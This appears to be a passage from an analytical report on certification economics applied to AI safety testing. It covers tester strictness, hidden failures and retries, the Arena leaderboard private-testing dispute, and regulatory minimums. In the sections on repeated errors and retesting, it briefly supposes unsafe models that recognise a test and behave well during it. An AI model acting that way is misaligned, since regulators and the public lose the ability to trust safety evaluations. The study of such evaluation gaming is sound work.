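The theory also predicts that better standards go to friendlier organisations. Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of the standards in each organisation's field as a proxy for quality. Friendliness averaged 1.7 in mature fields and 1.1 in others (p = 0.06). This evidence is weak because of the p-value, because maturity is a loose measure of how attractive a standard is, and because the coefficient in their regression table is −1.00, although they describe a positive relationship.

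One rival explanation is that powerful organisations that care about users demand more from sponsors. Chiao and colleagues answer it by extending the model to a case with only a few certifiers. A friendly certifier then has to demand large concessions to make its endorsement credible, and a tough one has to ask for little so that strong sponsors will come to it. The usual pattern, in which tougher certifiers demand more, can therefore disappear or reverse.

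They split the sample by how many other organisations worked in the same field. The regression with separate features fitted much better for organisations with many competitors than for those with few. But the coefficient on the overall friendliness score was similar in both halves, at −1.55 with many competitors and −1.32 with few. Each half contained fewer than thirty organisations, so these comparisons provide only weak evidence.

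In another extension, a sponsor may have a pending patent application that users will later need, and it chooses whether to disclose it. If the standard works well without the patent, the sponsor has less reason to hide the application, although disclosing it may help rivals. When disclosure helps rivals only a little, sponsors of good standards disclose, and users can infer that the silent sponsors have worse ones. When it helps rivals a lot, all sponsors stay silent. The model predicts that disclosure goes with higher prices, and the data are consistent with this. Of the organisations that required sponsors to disclose granted patents, 77% had a "reasonable" licensing rule and 5% required free licences. Among those without a disclosure requirement, the figures were 15% and 38%.

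These are correlations between the written rules of organisations at one point in time. They don't show which organisations a sponsor considered, how often each one rejected applicants or whether users trusted the tougher ones more. An organisation run by engineers might favour both consensus voting and free licences because its members like them, even if no sponsor compared organisations. Chiao and colleagues say that their regressions show correlation rather than causation if new organisations can't enter freely. The study supports the theory's prediction about concessions, but it has no direct evidence on strictness, which would require data on applications and rejections.

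### When people watch each other decide

So far a single audience has made one decision, but in Gill and Sgroi's 2005 working paper, people decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did. For an AI model, these could be large companies deciding whether to adopt it, or national regulators that watch each other. Each person starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be good or bad and gets a private impression that is right with probability p. They then endorse the model if it seems more likely to be good than bad, and flip a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

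Without a test, the first person endorses the model after a good impression and rejects it after a bad one, so everyone else can work out what that impression was. If it was good, a second person who also has a good impression endorses the model, while one who has a bad impression flips a coin because the two impressions cancel out.

If the third person sees two endorsements, they know that the first person's impression was good and that the second's probably was. Together these outweigh a bad impression of their own, so the third person endorses regardless of what they privately think. The fourth person learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them. Economists call this an informational cascade. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two people disagree, their impressions cancel out and the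 third person relies only on their own, as the first did.

A good model can fail because a couple of unlucky first impressions start a cascade in the wrong direction. Gill and Sgroi calculate that when private impressions are right 75% of the time, the chance that a wrong cascade has started by the tenth person is about one in five.

A public test before the first decision can prevent this. The tester gets two impressions of the same quality as everyone else's. As before, a stricter tester fails more of the models on which its two impressions conflict. If it passes half of these models, a pass carries exactly as much weight as one private impression. If the first person to decide has a bad impression, it cancels out the pass, and they flip a coin. If the tester is even slightly stricter, a pass outweighs a bad impression, so the first person endorses the model whatever their own impression,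 and so does everyone after them.

The next table gives a worked example based on their formulas. In it, private impressions are right 70% of the time, and ten people decide on average. The last column gives the expected number of endorsements for a safe model.

| Test | Strictness (τ) | After a pass | After a fail | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 7.4 |
| Most lenient available | 0.09 | First person follows own impression | Everyone rejects | 7.9 |
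| Slightly lenient | Just under 0.30 | First person follows own impression | Everyone rejects | 6.1 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | First person endorses or flips a coin | First person rejects or flips a coin | 7.5 |
| Slightly strict | Just over 0.30 | Everyone endorses | First person follows own impression | 8.8 |
| Strictest available | 0.51 | Everyone endorses | First person follows own impression | 8.0 |

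The slightly strict test is best. It fails safe models hardly more often than the neutral test does, but a pass convinces everybody, and the developer can still win approval after a fail. The slightly lenient test is worse than no test, because a fail guarantees refusal but a pass doesn't guarantee approval. Gill and Sgroi find that a barely strict test can bring up to 50% more endorsements than a neutral one, and the strictest test up to 25% more. They advise ruling out friendly reviewers and then picking the mildest of the critical ones.

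The formula for τ* gives almost the same answer. A person with a bad impression will endorse only if the test result alone has raised the belief to 0.7. With a starting belief of 0.5, a precision of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.7, τ* is 0.30. The developer has to go slightly beyond 0.30 only because people flip a coin when the evidence is balanced.

Lerner and Tirole found no use for a certifier biased against the sponsor. Gill and Sgroi say their result differs because users in Lerner and Tirole's model have no private information, so the certifier never has to overcome a user's bad impression. Gill and Sgroi's result also depends on the starting belief being one half. If the starting belief were 0.3 in the worked example, even a pass on the strictest of these tests would only just cancel out one bad impression.

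The people in this theoretical model see each other's decisions but never how the product turns out. In the example, an unsafe AI model passes the slightly strict test 30% of the time, and once it passes, everyone endorses it permanently, no matter how many of them have private doubts. With real AI models, later customers would eventually learn of accidents and complaints, which could break the cascade.

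### Competing for the same buyer

When a developer has a rival, the threshold it must meet depends on the rival's result, because its own result has to look better. Banerjee and colleagues studied this case with two firms that don't know their own quality. The buyer picks the firm that passed if only one did, and the firm that took the harder test if both passed or both failed. In equilibrium, the firms choose their cut-offs at random.

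This tie-break gives each firm a strong reason to choose a slightly harder test than its rival. Suppose both take a test that half of all products fail, so each wins half the time. If one firm switches to a slightly harder test, it loses only when it fails and the other passes, so it wins 75% of the time. But the firms can't keep raising the difficulty forever, because against a rival whose test almost every product fails, a firm can take a trivially easy test, pass it and nearly always win. Since neither firm can settle on a fixed level of difficulty, they randomise.

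Banerjee and colleagues compared how often the buyer ends up with the worse product under different arrangements:

| Who chooses the tests | Buyer gets the worse product |
|---|---|
| Buyer gives both firms the test that half of products fail | 25.0% |
| Firms choose freely | 23.1% |
| Firms choose, but can't take a test that more than 79% of products fail | 23.0% |
| Buyer draws each firm's test at random from the middle half of the range | 20.8% |
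| Buyer gives one firm a test that a third of products fail and the other a test that two thirds fail | 16.7% |

Competition serves the buyer better than giving both firms the best common test, because different tests help the buyer tell two similar products apart. A buyer that controls the tests can do even better by choosing a different one for each firm.

Banning the hardest tests helps very little, because firms often switch to the hardest test still allowed. If they can't take any test that more than 79% of products fail, the paper's formula implies that each firm takes the hardest one allowed about 31% of the time. A tighter limit can increase the buyer's errors. If firms can't take any test that more than half of products fail, both always take the hardest one allowed, and the buyer's error rate rises to 25%.

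AI developers compete in this way when a customer wants only one model and compares test results. A regulator can approve both rivals, so they don't compete for approval. Each would still choose the most lenient test that satisfies the regulator, unless passing a stricter one also wins it customers.

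## Hidden failures, repeated attempts and testers that compete for clients

So far, we have assumed that each developer takes one test and that everyone sees the result. In practice, a developer may be able to hide a failed test, try again or go to a less strict tester.

### When hiding a fail helps

Hiding a fail doesn't help if the audience knows that the test took place, because a developer with a pass would show it. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) traces the general argument to several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. If sellers know their quality and can prove it for free, the best ones do so. The best of those still silent then gain by doing the same, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst are silent.

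*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price. In Dye's model, as Asseyer and Weksler describe it, some sellers have no evidence to show, so sellers with bad evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Thirty of the hundred developers in the earlier worked example have safe models. Suppose precision is 0.5 and half of the developers never took a test, for reasons unrelated to safety, and the audience can't tell which half. On the most lenient test, about 17.5 of the 35 unsafe models tested fail. Their developers stay silent, so the audience can't distinguish them from the 50 untested developers. Of these 67.5 silent developers, 15 have safe models, so the audience puts the probability that a silent developer's model is safe at 0.22. For the developers that failed, a public result would have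 reduced that probability to zero. For the untested developers, the hidden failures lower it from 0.30 to 0.22.

Hiding a fail helps a developer less when testing is common. If only ten of the hundred developers had gone untested, trust in a developer that reported no result would be just 0.07. Hiding also helps less on the strictest test, because failing it is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Trust on that test is 0.24 if the developer hides the fail and 0.18 if it discloses it.

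A developer that needs a regulator's approval gains nothing by staying silent about a test result if the regulator would refuse an untested model. But suppose the regulator starts with a belief of 0.7 that a model is safe, approves models at 0.5 or above, and knows that half of all developers are untested. When a developer stays silent, the regulator's belief falls only to 0.61, so the regulator approves some models that it would have refused if it had seen them fail the most lenient test.

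### Trying again until the model passes

Hiding a fail helps a developer much more if it can take the test again. In the next worked example, every developer gets the same number of tries and shows only a pass, and the audience knows this. Precision is 0.5, the starting belief is 0.3, and each try is independent, so a model that was lucky once is no more likely to be lucky again.

| Hidden tries | Unsafe model passes most lenient test | Belief after that pass | Safe model passes strictest test | Belief after that pass |
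|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1 |

When a model gets three tries at the most lenient test, a pass is almost no evidence that it is safe, because seven in eight unsafe models pass at least once. No unsafe model passes the strictest test, so extra tries there help only safe models.

A safe model fails all n tries with probability τⁿ, and an unsafe one with probability (τ + κ)ⁿ. The tries therefore work like a single test with a strictness of τⁿ and a precision of (τ + κ)ⁿ − τⁿ. If one try has a precision of 0.5, three tries have a precision of 0.125 on the most lenient test, 0.875 on the strictest, and 0.41 on the test halfway between them. On that halfway test, a pass after three tries raises belief that the model is safe to 0.42, instead of 0.56 with one try.

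Hidden retries can reverse the rule that a developer facing a friendly audience should take the most lenient test. At a starting belief of 0.7, a safe developer with one try can expect trust of 0.82 on the most lenient test and 0.77 on the strictest. With two hidden tries, it can expect 0.76 on the most lenient test and 0.84 on the strictest, so the strictest test is better.

This depends on a pass on the strictest test proving that a model is safe. Suppose unsafe models pass a strict test 5% of the time and safe ones 55%. A pass on a single try then raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.3 to 0.83. If the developer can try ten times and hide the failures, 40% of unsafe models pass at least once, and a reported pass raises the probability to only 0.52.

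A regulator that knows about the retries can demand a stricter test. With a starting belief of 0.3, a precision of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the regulator needs a strictness of 0.125 if there is one try and about 0.34 if there are three hidden tries. Even with the stricter test, the three tries raise a safe model's chance of approval from 87.5% to 96% and an unsafe model's from 37.5% to 41%. A regulator that doesn't know about the retries would keep accepting the old test, which 76% of unsafe models would pass within three tries.

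If every result is published, repeated testing strengthens the evidence instead of weakening it. When a model takes the most lenient test three times in public and passes each time, belief that it is safe rises from 0.3 to 0.77, compared with 0.33 when fails stay hidden. A safe developer would gladly accept publication, because its model never fails that test. On the strictest test, a single pass already proves that a model is safe, so publishing fails makes no difference to a model that passes.

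All these figures change if errors repeat. An unsafe model that recognises a test and behaves well during it will probably do so again. If every error repeats, extra tries have no effect, and a pass on the most lenient test still raises belief to 0.46. In a mixed case, a quarter of unsafe models always pass the most lenient test, a quarter always fail it, and the rest have an even chance of passing each time. About 69% of unsafe models then pass within three tries, and such a pass raises belief to 0.38.

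Developers also change their models between attempts. If the change removes the danger, the next attempt is the first test of a different, safer model, and it is fine to disregard the earlier failure. If the developer has only trained the model to do well on this test, a later pass is weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

### Why testers keep rejections secret

A developer that fails a strict test can also move on to an easier one. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models this, with academic journals as the main example. In its model, a product's quality is high, low or so bad that nobody would buy it. A strict tester certifies only high quality, while a lenient one also certifies low quality. Unlike the firm in Gill and Sgroi's models, sellers initially know no more about their product's quality than buyers do. Tests make no mistakes, so trying the same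 tester twice is pointless.

A seller can go straight to the lenient tester, or try the demanding one first and go to the lenient one if rejected. A second test takes time, but buyers usually don't find out about the rejection.

Suppose a high-quality product is worth 1 to buyers and a low-quality one 0.4, both are equally likely, and a delay costs a tenth of the price. If all sellers went straight to the lenient tester, products with its certificate would sell for 0.7. A seller that tried the demanding tester first would have an even chance of getting 1 or, after a delay, 0.63, for an average of 0.815. So every seller tries the demanding tester first.

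But then only rejected products carry the lenient certificate, and buyers who understand this pay just 0.4 for them. Sellers get 0.68 on average, less than the 0.70 they would get if they all went to the lenient tester. No seller can avoid this loss by going straight to the lenient tester alone, because that now brings only 0.4.

Farhi and colleagues call this loss of standing stigma. The more sellers try the demanding tester first, the worse the lenient certificate looks, which gives other sellers more reason to do the same. If a delay cost half the price, the example would have two stable outcomes, one in which every seller tries the demanding tester first and one in which none does. Farhi and colleagues assume that sellers then settle on the outcome that is better for them.

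If a regulator makes testers publish rejections, a rejected seller can no longer pass for one that was never rejected. Sellers would get 0.68 from trying the demanding tester first, so they go straight to the lenient one and get 0.70. The extra 0.02 comes from avoiding delays. Farhi and colleagues prove that requiring testers to publish rejections never makes sellers as a group worse off, even though each seller would rather hide its own.

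Buyers may lose from openness because they end up knowing less. The certificate showed whether quality was high or low when every seller aimed high, but once they all go to the lenient tester, buyers learn only that the product isn't terrible.

Whether this hurts them depends on prices. In one of the paper's examples, some buyers will pay more than others, but the seller must charge everyone the same price. The keener buyers get a bargain only when the price is low enough for the others to buy too. If products of average quality are good enough to sell to everyone, openness extends that bargain from the high-quality products to all products. Otherwise, the seller charges a price that only the keener buyers will pay, and they lose the bargain.

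Openness can also make products worse. In an extension where sellers can work to raise their quality, they try harder when a demanding tester will reward them for it. Once they all go to the lenient tester, they have less reason to try. But Farhi and colleagues say the case for openness is stronger if buyers are naive, since they won't suspect that a lenient certificate may follow a rejection.

Testers won't publish rejections on their own, because a demanding tester that did would lose clients to one that didn't. If there is only one demanding tester, it can also charge a higher fee by keeping rejections secret. In the worked example, sellers would pay it up to 0.115, the difference between 0.815 and 0.70. If it published rejections, they wouldn't use it even for free.

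Farhi and colleagues also consider sellers with a private hunch about their quality. The confident ones go to the demanding tester and the others to the lenient one, so even choosing a lenient tester counts against a seller. Testers still keep rejections secret. Publishing them wouldn't help a tester with no rivals charge confident sellers more, because publication hurts those sellers the least.

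This pattern fits many certifiers. Academic journals, bond raters and certifiers of organic food usually don't reveal whom they rejected. The main exceptions are exams chosen by the people who use the results, such as the tests American colleges require from applicants. But in 2009 the College Board began letting students choose which SAT scores colleges would see, and critics wondered whether it was responding to a rival exam that already allowed this.

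Farhi and colleagues attribute secrecy to sellers choosing their testers, whether or not the sellers also pay them. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers but relies on them for model access would therefore face the same pressure to keep bad results quiet.

A tester can reduce stigma by reporting the exact quality instead of a pass or fail. In the worked example, a seller could go straight to such a tester and get 1 or 0.4 without delay, for an average of 0.70. If the detailed report costs less than 0.02, this is better than aiming high and falling back.

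### How much a profit-seeking tester reveals

A tester can please its clients by keeping rejections secret, and also by how it designs the test. In a 1999 article, Alessandro Lizzeri studied a tester paid by sellers who know their own quality, where the public knows which sellers are clients. A tester without competitors may reveal nothing about its clients, or only that they meet a minimal standard. Competition can lead testers to reveal quality fully.

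Developers can end up paying for an uninformative certificate to avoid the suspicion that their models are bad. In one example, three kinds of model are equally common and are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to customers. A tester that reveals exact values can charge 0.5, which two thirds of developers will pay, or 1, which only the best third will pay. Either way, it earns 0.33 per developer. A tester that reveals nothing can charge every developer 0.5, as long as customers assume that a developer without a certificate has a worthless model.

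Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who don't know their product's quality before the test and can hide a bad result. Buyers can't see which sellers took the test. A good product is also worth more to a seller who keeps it, which economists call common values. Similarly, a good AI model might be worth more to a developer that uses it internally.

Suppose now that nobody can tell the three kinds of model apart, and that a developer who keeps its model gets 80% of the model's value, or 0.4 on average. If every developer took an exact test, a model with no reported result would be presumed worthless, so an untested developer would keep its model. Testing would raise a developer's expected income from 0.4 to 0.5, so the tester could charge at most 0.1.

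The tester can instead charge 0.23, a fee at which three in seven developers take the test. The silent group then includes enough untested developers that a silent developer can sell its model at 0.4. This makes the test more valuable, because a developer with a worthless model can hide the result and still get 0.4. The tester earns 0.1 per developer in the market, the same as before, from fewer than half as many tests.

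The tester's own pricing can cause the situation Dye described, in which bad results stay hidden among the untested. Asseyer and Weksler show that this happens under any test the tester would choose, as long as certification costs the tester even a small amount.

A regulator that wants customers to learn as much as possible should therefore choose a less precise test. Suppose it makes the tester pass half of the best models and fail all others. A failed model is then worth 0.4 on average, so failing does the developer limited harm, and the tester earns the most by selling to everyone. One in six models gets proof that it is among the best, compared with one in seven under the exact test. Customers can no longer pick out the middling models, but by economists' usual measure they learn more overall. Asseyer and Weksler caution that more information isn't the same as more welfare. In their basic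 model, every product sells with or without a test, so testing only adds an expense.

Bouvard and Lévy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, found another reason for a tester to avoid high precision. In their model, sellers know the quality of their own products. The test passes every good product and some bad ones, which makes it a most lenient test. Good sellers want the tester to have a reputation for accuracy, so that buyers believe a pass. Bad sellers also want buyers to believe a pass, but they need a reasonable chance of getting one.

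An example shows why a moderate reputation can pay best. Thirty developers have safe models and seventy have unsafe ones. The test costs 0.1, and a safe developer could earn 0.5 without being tested.

| Perceived precision | Who applies | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Nobody | 0 |
| 0.8 | Everyone | 100 |
| 0.95 | Only safe developers | 30 |

At a strictness of 0.6, a pass would give a developer a trust level of at most 0.52 if every developer applied. Safe developers need a trust level of 0.6 to cover the fee and the income they give up, so they don't apply, and without them a pass has no value. At a strictness of 0.95, an unsafe model passes so rarely that its developer can't expect to recover the fee. The tester earns the most at a strictness between these two, where safe developers make its certificate credible and unsafe developers add to its income.

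A tester with too good a reputation may even put effort into becoming less accurate, to show future clients that it is easy to deal with. In Bouvard and Lévy's model, a second tester reduces this temptation if each seller can use only one, because good sellers go to the more accurate tester and bad sellers can't profit from using a tester that good sellers avoid. If sellers can use both, they do, and the temptation grows because each tester has a reason to be less precise to offset the other's precision. An AI developer can cite several outside testers at once, so having more of them may not make each one more accurate.

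### Private testing on a public leaderboard

AI developers have been able to test models privately on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and choose which results to publish. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, which measures how much people like its answers, not how safe it is.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many variants of a model there without publishing all the scores. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

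To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, publishing only the best of 20 variants raised a developer's score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Many of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

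In its reply, Arena disputed the 100-point figure, saying the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores behind it. Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes come in. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. It also said that any developer may test variants privately, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

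These estimates differ partly because they assume different spreads in scores. The two copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 if these are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27. Luck alone is unlikely to produce that much spread, so much of the simulated gain probably comes from real differences between variants.

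Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the better variant. This is fair if visitors' votes reflect general quality. But a developer may instead find the variant that best suits Arena's voters, and new votes won't correct for that.

Private testing also gives developers data to learn from. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site.

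Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest score. Simon Willison replied on his weblog that this misses the most important point, because a developer can still submit dozens of models, release the one that scores highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and the release of all votes behind the public leaderboard from July. Its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) labels a model's score preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026) lets some models appear on the leaderboard shortly before release if their developers confirm in writing that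 they will release the same model. It also says that Arena can't stop testing a public model once the test has begun.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The undated policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished.

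Collecting new votes after release helps correct for lucky results, and repeating a safety test after release would do the same. In the worked example with three hidden tries at the most lenient test, a pass raised the belief that the model is safe from 0.3 to 0.33. If the released model then passes the same test once more in public, that belief rises to 0.49, slightly above the 0.46 that a single public test would have given. Retesting fails when errors repeat, because an unsafe model that passed by recognising the test would pass again.

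## The strictness the public needs and the rules that can secure it

A developer chooses the test that pays it best, but the public usually needs a stricter one. Suppose that deploying a safe model brings the public a benefit B, that deploying an unsafe one costs it h, and that developers deploy a model only if it passes. The public's average net gain from a test is then

net gain = μ(1 − τ)B − (1 − μ)(1 − τ − κ)h

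The first part is the benefit from safe models that pass, and the second is the harm from false passes. A stricter test lowers both pass rates equally, so the public loses benefits in proportion to μB and avoids harm in proportion to (1 − μ)h. Neither rate changes as strictness rises, so the public's best test is at one end of the range. It is the strictest test if

μ < h / (h + B)

The right-hand side is the belief at which deployment breaks even. As in the earlier safeguards example, it is 0.9 if an unsafe model does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good (h = 9B). A developer whose reward rises with trust turns lenient at 0.5, whatever h is, because harm to other people doesn't reduce its revenue.

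This worked example uses h = 9B and a precision of 0.5:

| Starting belief | Developer's choice | Public's gain, most lenient test | Public's gain, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Strictest | −2.85B | 0.15B |
| 0.7 | Most lenient | −0.65B | 0.35B |
| 0.95 | Most lenient | 0.73B | 0.48B |

The developer and the public agree on how strict the test should be when the audience is very doubtful or almost certain. When the audience's belief is 0.7, they disagree, and the developer's choice leaves the public worse off than if nobody deployed anything.

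The developer's switching point of 0.5 assumes that a failed model still earns some money, perhaps as a restricted version that can do little harm. If a fail ended all sales, only the revenue after a pass would count, and the developer would switch to a lenient test at κ/(1 + κ). At a precision κ of 0.5, that is one third, so the range of disagreement would be wider.

When strictness comes from a cut-off on a score, the public doesn't want an extreme either, but it wants a higher cut-off than the developer. In the earlier example, safe models score 60 on average and unsafe ones score 40. At a starting belief of 0.7, the developer's best cut-off is about 47 and the public's is about 57. Moving from the developer's cut-off to the public's turns the public's loss of 0.02B into a gain of 0.31B. At a starting belief of 0.3, the best cut-offs are about 53 for the developer and 65 for the public.

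### Why a regulator's approval isn't enough

Giving a regulator the power to approve or refuse deployment does not solve the problem, because the developer chooses the most lenient test that still convinces the regulator. If the regulator cares about the public and h is 9B, its approval threshold is 0.9, and a pass on that test only just meets it. Deployment then only just breaks even for the public.

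At a starting belief of 0.3 and a precision of 0.5, this test, with a strictness of 0.475, passes 52.5% of safe models and 2.5% of unsafe ones. The public gains 0.3 × 0.525B, or 0.1575B, from the safe models and loses 0.7 × 0.025 × 9B, also 0.1575B, from the unsafe ones. Its net gain is zero, the same as if the regulator banned every model. The strictest test would give the public a net gain of 0.15B and lower a safe developer's chance of approval by only 2.5 percentage points.

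The regulator can do better by demanding more evidence than it needs. If it insists on a belief of 0.95 that the model is safe, the developer picks a strictness of about 0.49 and the public gains 0.08B. If it insists on certainty, the public gets the full 0.15B. But this policy is hard to keep. Once a model's pass justifies a belief of 0.92, approving it does more good than harm, and a developer that expects the regulator to give in will choose a less strict test. A rule that removes the regulator's discretion can make the threat of rejection believable.

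### A legal minimum strictness

The law could set a minimum strictness and let developers choose any test at or above it. Even a modest minimum can have a large effect on a developer whose reward rises with trust. The next table shows this for a starting belief of 0.7 and a precision of 0.5. In this case, the strictest test has a strictness of 0.5 and gives a safe developer an expected trust of 0.769.

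| Legal minimum | Safe developer's expected trust at the minimum | Test the developer takes | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.824 | Most lenient | −0.65B |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | The minimum | −0.45B |
| 0.2 | 0.769 | The minimum or the strictest | −0.25B or 0.35B |
| 0.3 | 0.764 | Strictest | 0.35B |

The developer prefers a test at either end of the range to one in the middle. As the legal minimum rises, the most lenient test allowed moves towards the middle, and once the minimum passes 0.2, the developer chooses the strictest test even though the law doesn't require it.

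In general, the developer switches when the legal minimum exceeds κ(2μ − 1). A minimum can cause this switch only if the audience expects fewer than half of all models to pass the strictest test. For example, at a precision of 0.8, 56% would pass, and the developer would stay at the minimum however high the law set it.

The developer's reason to jump to the strictest test is also weak. When the minimum is 0.3, switching raises its expected trust by less than 0.006. The strictest test fails a safe model 50% of the time, compared with 30% at the minimum, so an extra penalty for failing equal to 3% of full trust would keep the developer at the minimum. The developer would also stay there if a failed model received no trust.

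When a regulator approves or refuses deployment, there is no jump, because the developer gains nothing from a stronger pass. It chooses the legal minimum or the most lenient test that would convince the regulator, whichever is stricter. With a threshold of 0.9 and a starting belief of 0.7, the most lenient convincing test has a strictness of 0.325. A legal minimum of 0.3 therefore changes nothing, while a minimum of 0.4 brings the public 0.15B. To get the full 0.35B, the law has to require the strictest test.

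Writing such a law is hard because measuring strictness requires a large set of models known to be safe, and nobody has one. A regulator can more easily limit how often a model may misbehave during a test. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the competent authority must publicly fix an acceptable failure probability before any technical check begins, and must also define the range of inputs that the certificate covers. Engineering alone can't determine these numbers, because they depend on how much risk society should accept.

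*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes combining a company's own standard with a public minimum. The company states how robust its system is and how much decline it would tolerate. The required pass rate is the claimed level minus that decline, or the minimum for the field, whichever is higher. If the minimum were 85%, a company that claimed 95% and tolerated a drop of 5 points would have to reach 90%, while a company that claimed only 80% would have to reach 85%. A company can lower its own standard by claiming less, so the minimum provides most of the protection. The proposal does record where each number came from, so that an assessor can challenge it.

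### Tests that unsafe developers can't afford to take

The analysis so far has treated the number of unsafe models submitted as fixed, but a strict test can also discourage developers from submitting them. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, developed this idea for products such as new drugs, whose makers know more about them than the regulator does.

If applying costs k and approval is worth b, the developer of an unsafe model expects to earn b times the false-pass rate. Applying doesn't pay if

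false-pass rate ≤ k / b

If approval is worth $200 million, a $10 million test therefore deters developers of unsafe models from applying as long as no more than 5% of unsafe models pass. If approval is worth $10 billion, the limit is 0.1%.

Safe developers still apply. At a precision of 0.5, a test that passes 5% of unsafe models passes 55% of safe ones, so a safe developer with $200 million at stake can expect $110 million from an application that costs $10 million. At a starting belief of 0.3, the public also gets more than it would from the strictest test, 0.165B instead of 0.15B, because unsafe developers stay out and a slightly larger share of safe models passes.

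If deterrence works, only safe developers apply, so every model that fails the test is actually safe. The regulator must still refuse these models, because unsafe developers would also apply if it started approving them.

Researchers commonly limit false positives to 5% before trying to reduce false negatives, although a regulator would normally weigh the two errors against each other. Tetenov notes that if errors count in proportion to their size, a cautious regulator would have to weigh false approvals about 102 times as heavily as false rejections to justify a 5% limit. A weight of 3 would justify a limit of 34%. Deterrence helps explain the low limit, because the false-positive rate determines who applies.

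His rule suits a regulator that does not know how many applicants are bad. If all applicants are bad, the best outcome is to approve nothing, and any test that keeps them from applying achieves this. Among those tests, the one with a false-pass rate of exactly k/b rejects the fewest good applicants. A later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), put this rate at around 15% for an average Phase III drug trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval.

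Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show that a trial can fail to deter companies with ineffective drugs when profits are high. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. Lowering the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make the company expect to lose $5 million again.

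They also apply the calculation to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules, assuming that Phase III trials cost $50 million. The table shows what a company could expect to earn by testing a drug it knows is useless.

| Evidence required | False-pass rate | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | $13m |
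| One trial with a stricter limit | 0.5% | −$45m | $0m | $450m |
| Either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | $444m | $4.9bn |

The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

Bates and colleagues' main contribution is a scheme for regulators that don't know what approval is worth to the applicant. The applicant pays for the trial and picks from a menu of licences, each capping its profit at an amount that depends on the evidence. The only condition is that the expected cap for an ineffective product must not exceed the cost of the trial. With a $10 million trial, an applicant could choose a test with a 5% false-pass rate and a licence to earn up to $200 million, or a test with a 0.1% false-pass rate and a licence to earn up to $10 billion. An applicant that expects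 larger profits chooses the stricter test because it needs the higher cap.

For AI, this could mean limiting a model's revenue or number of users based on how strong the safety evidence is. Somebody would have to enforce the limit, though. The FDA doesn't cap profits, and a revenue limit wouldn't contain a model that could do catastrophic harm with few users.

### Where deterrence can fail

Developers are rarely certain about their models. On the $10 million test above, a developer that gives its model a 10% chance of being safe has a 10% chance of passing. With $200 million at stake, its expected payoff is $20 million, so it applies. If h is 9B, each such application gives the public an expected loss of 0.35B, which the strictest test would avoid.

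Tetenov shows that his rule can still keep out harmful proposals from uncertain applicants under some conditions, including that the applicant's reward doesn't rise faster and faster with quality. In his example where the reward does rise this way, approval is worth nothing to the applicant if its proposal is harmful and 10 if it is very good, and a trial costs 0.5. An applicant that thinks its proposal is 90% likely to be harmful still expects to gain 0.34, while the regulator expects to lose 0.06. AI developers may be in a similar position if most of the profit goes to the few best models.

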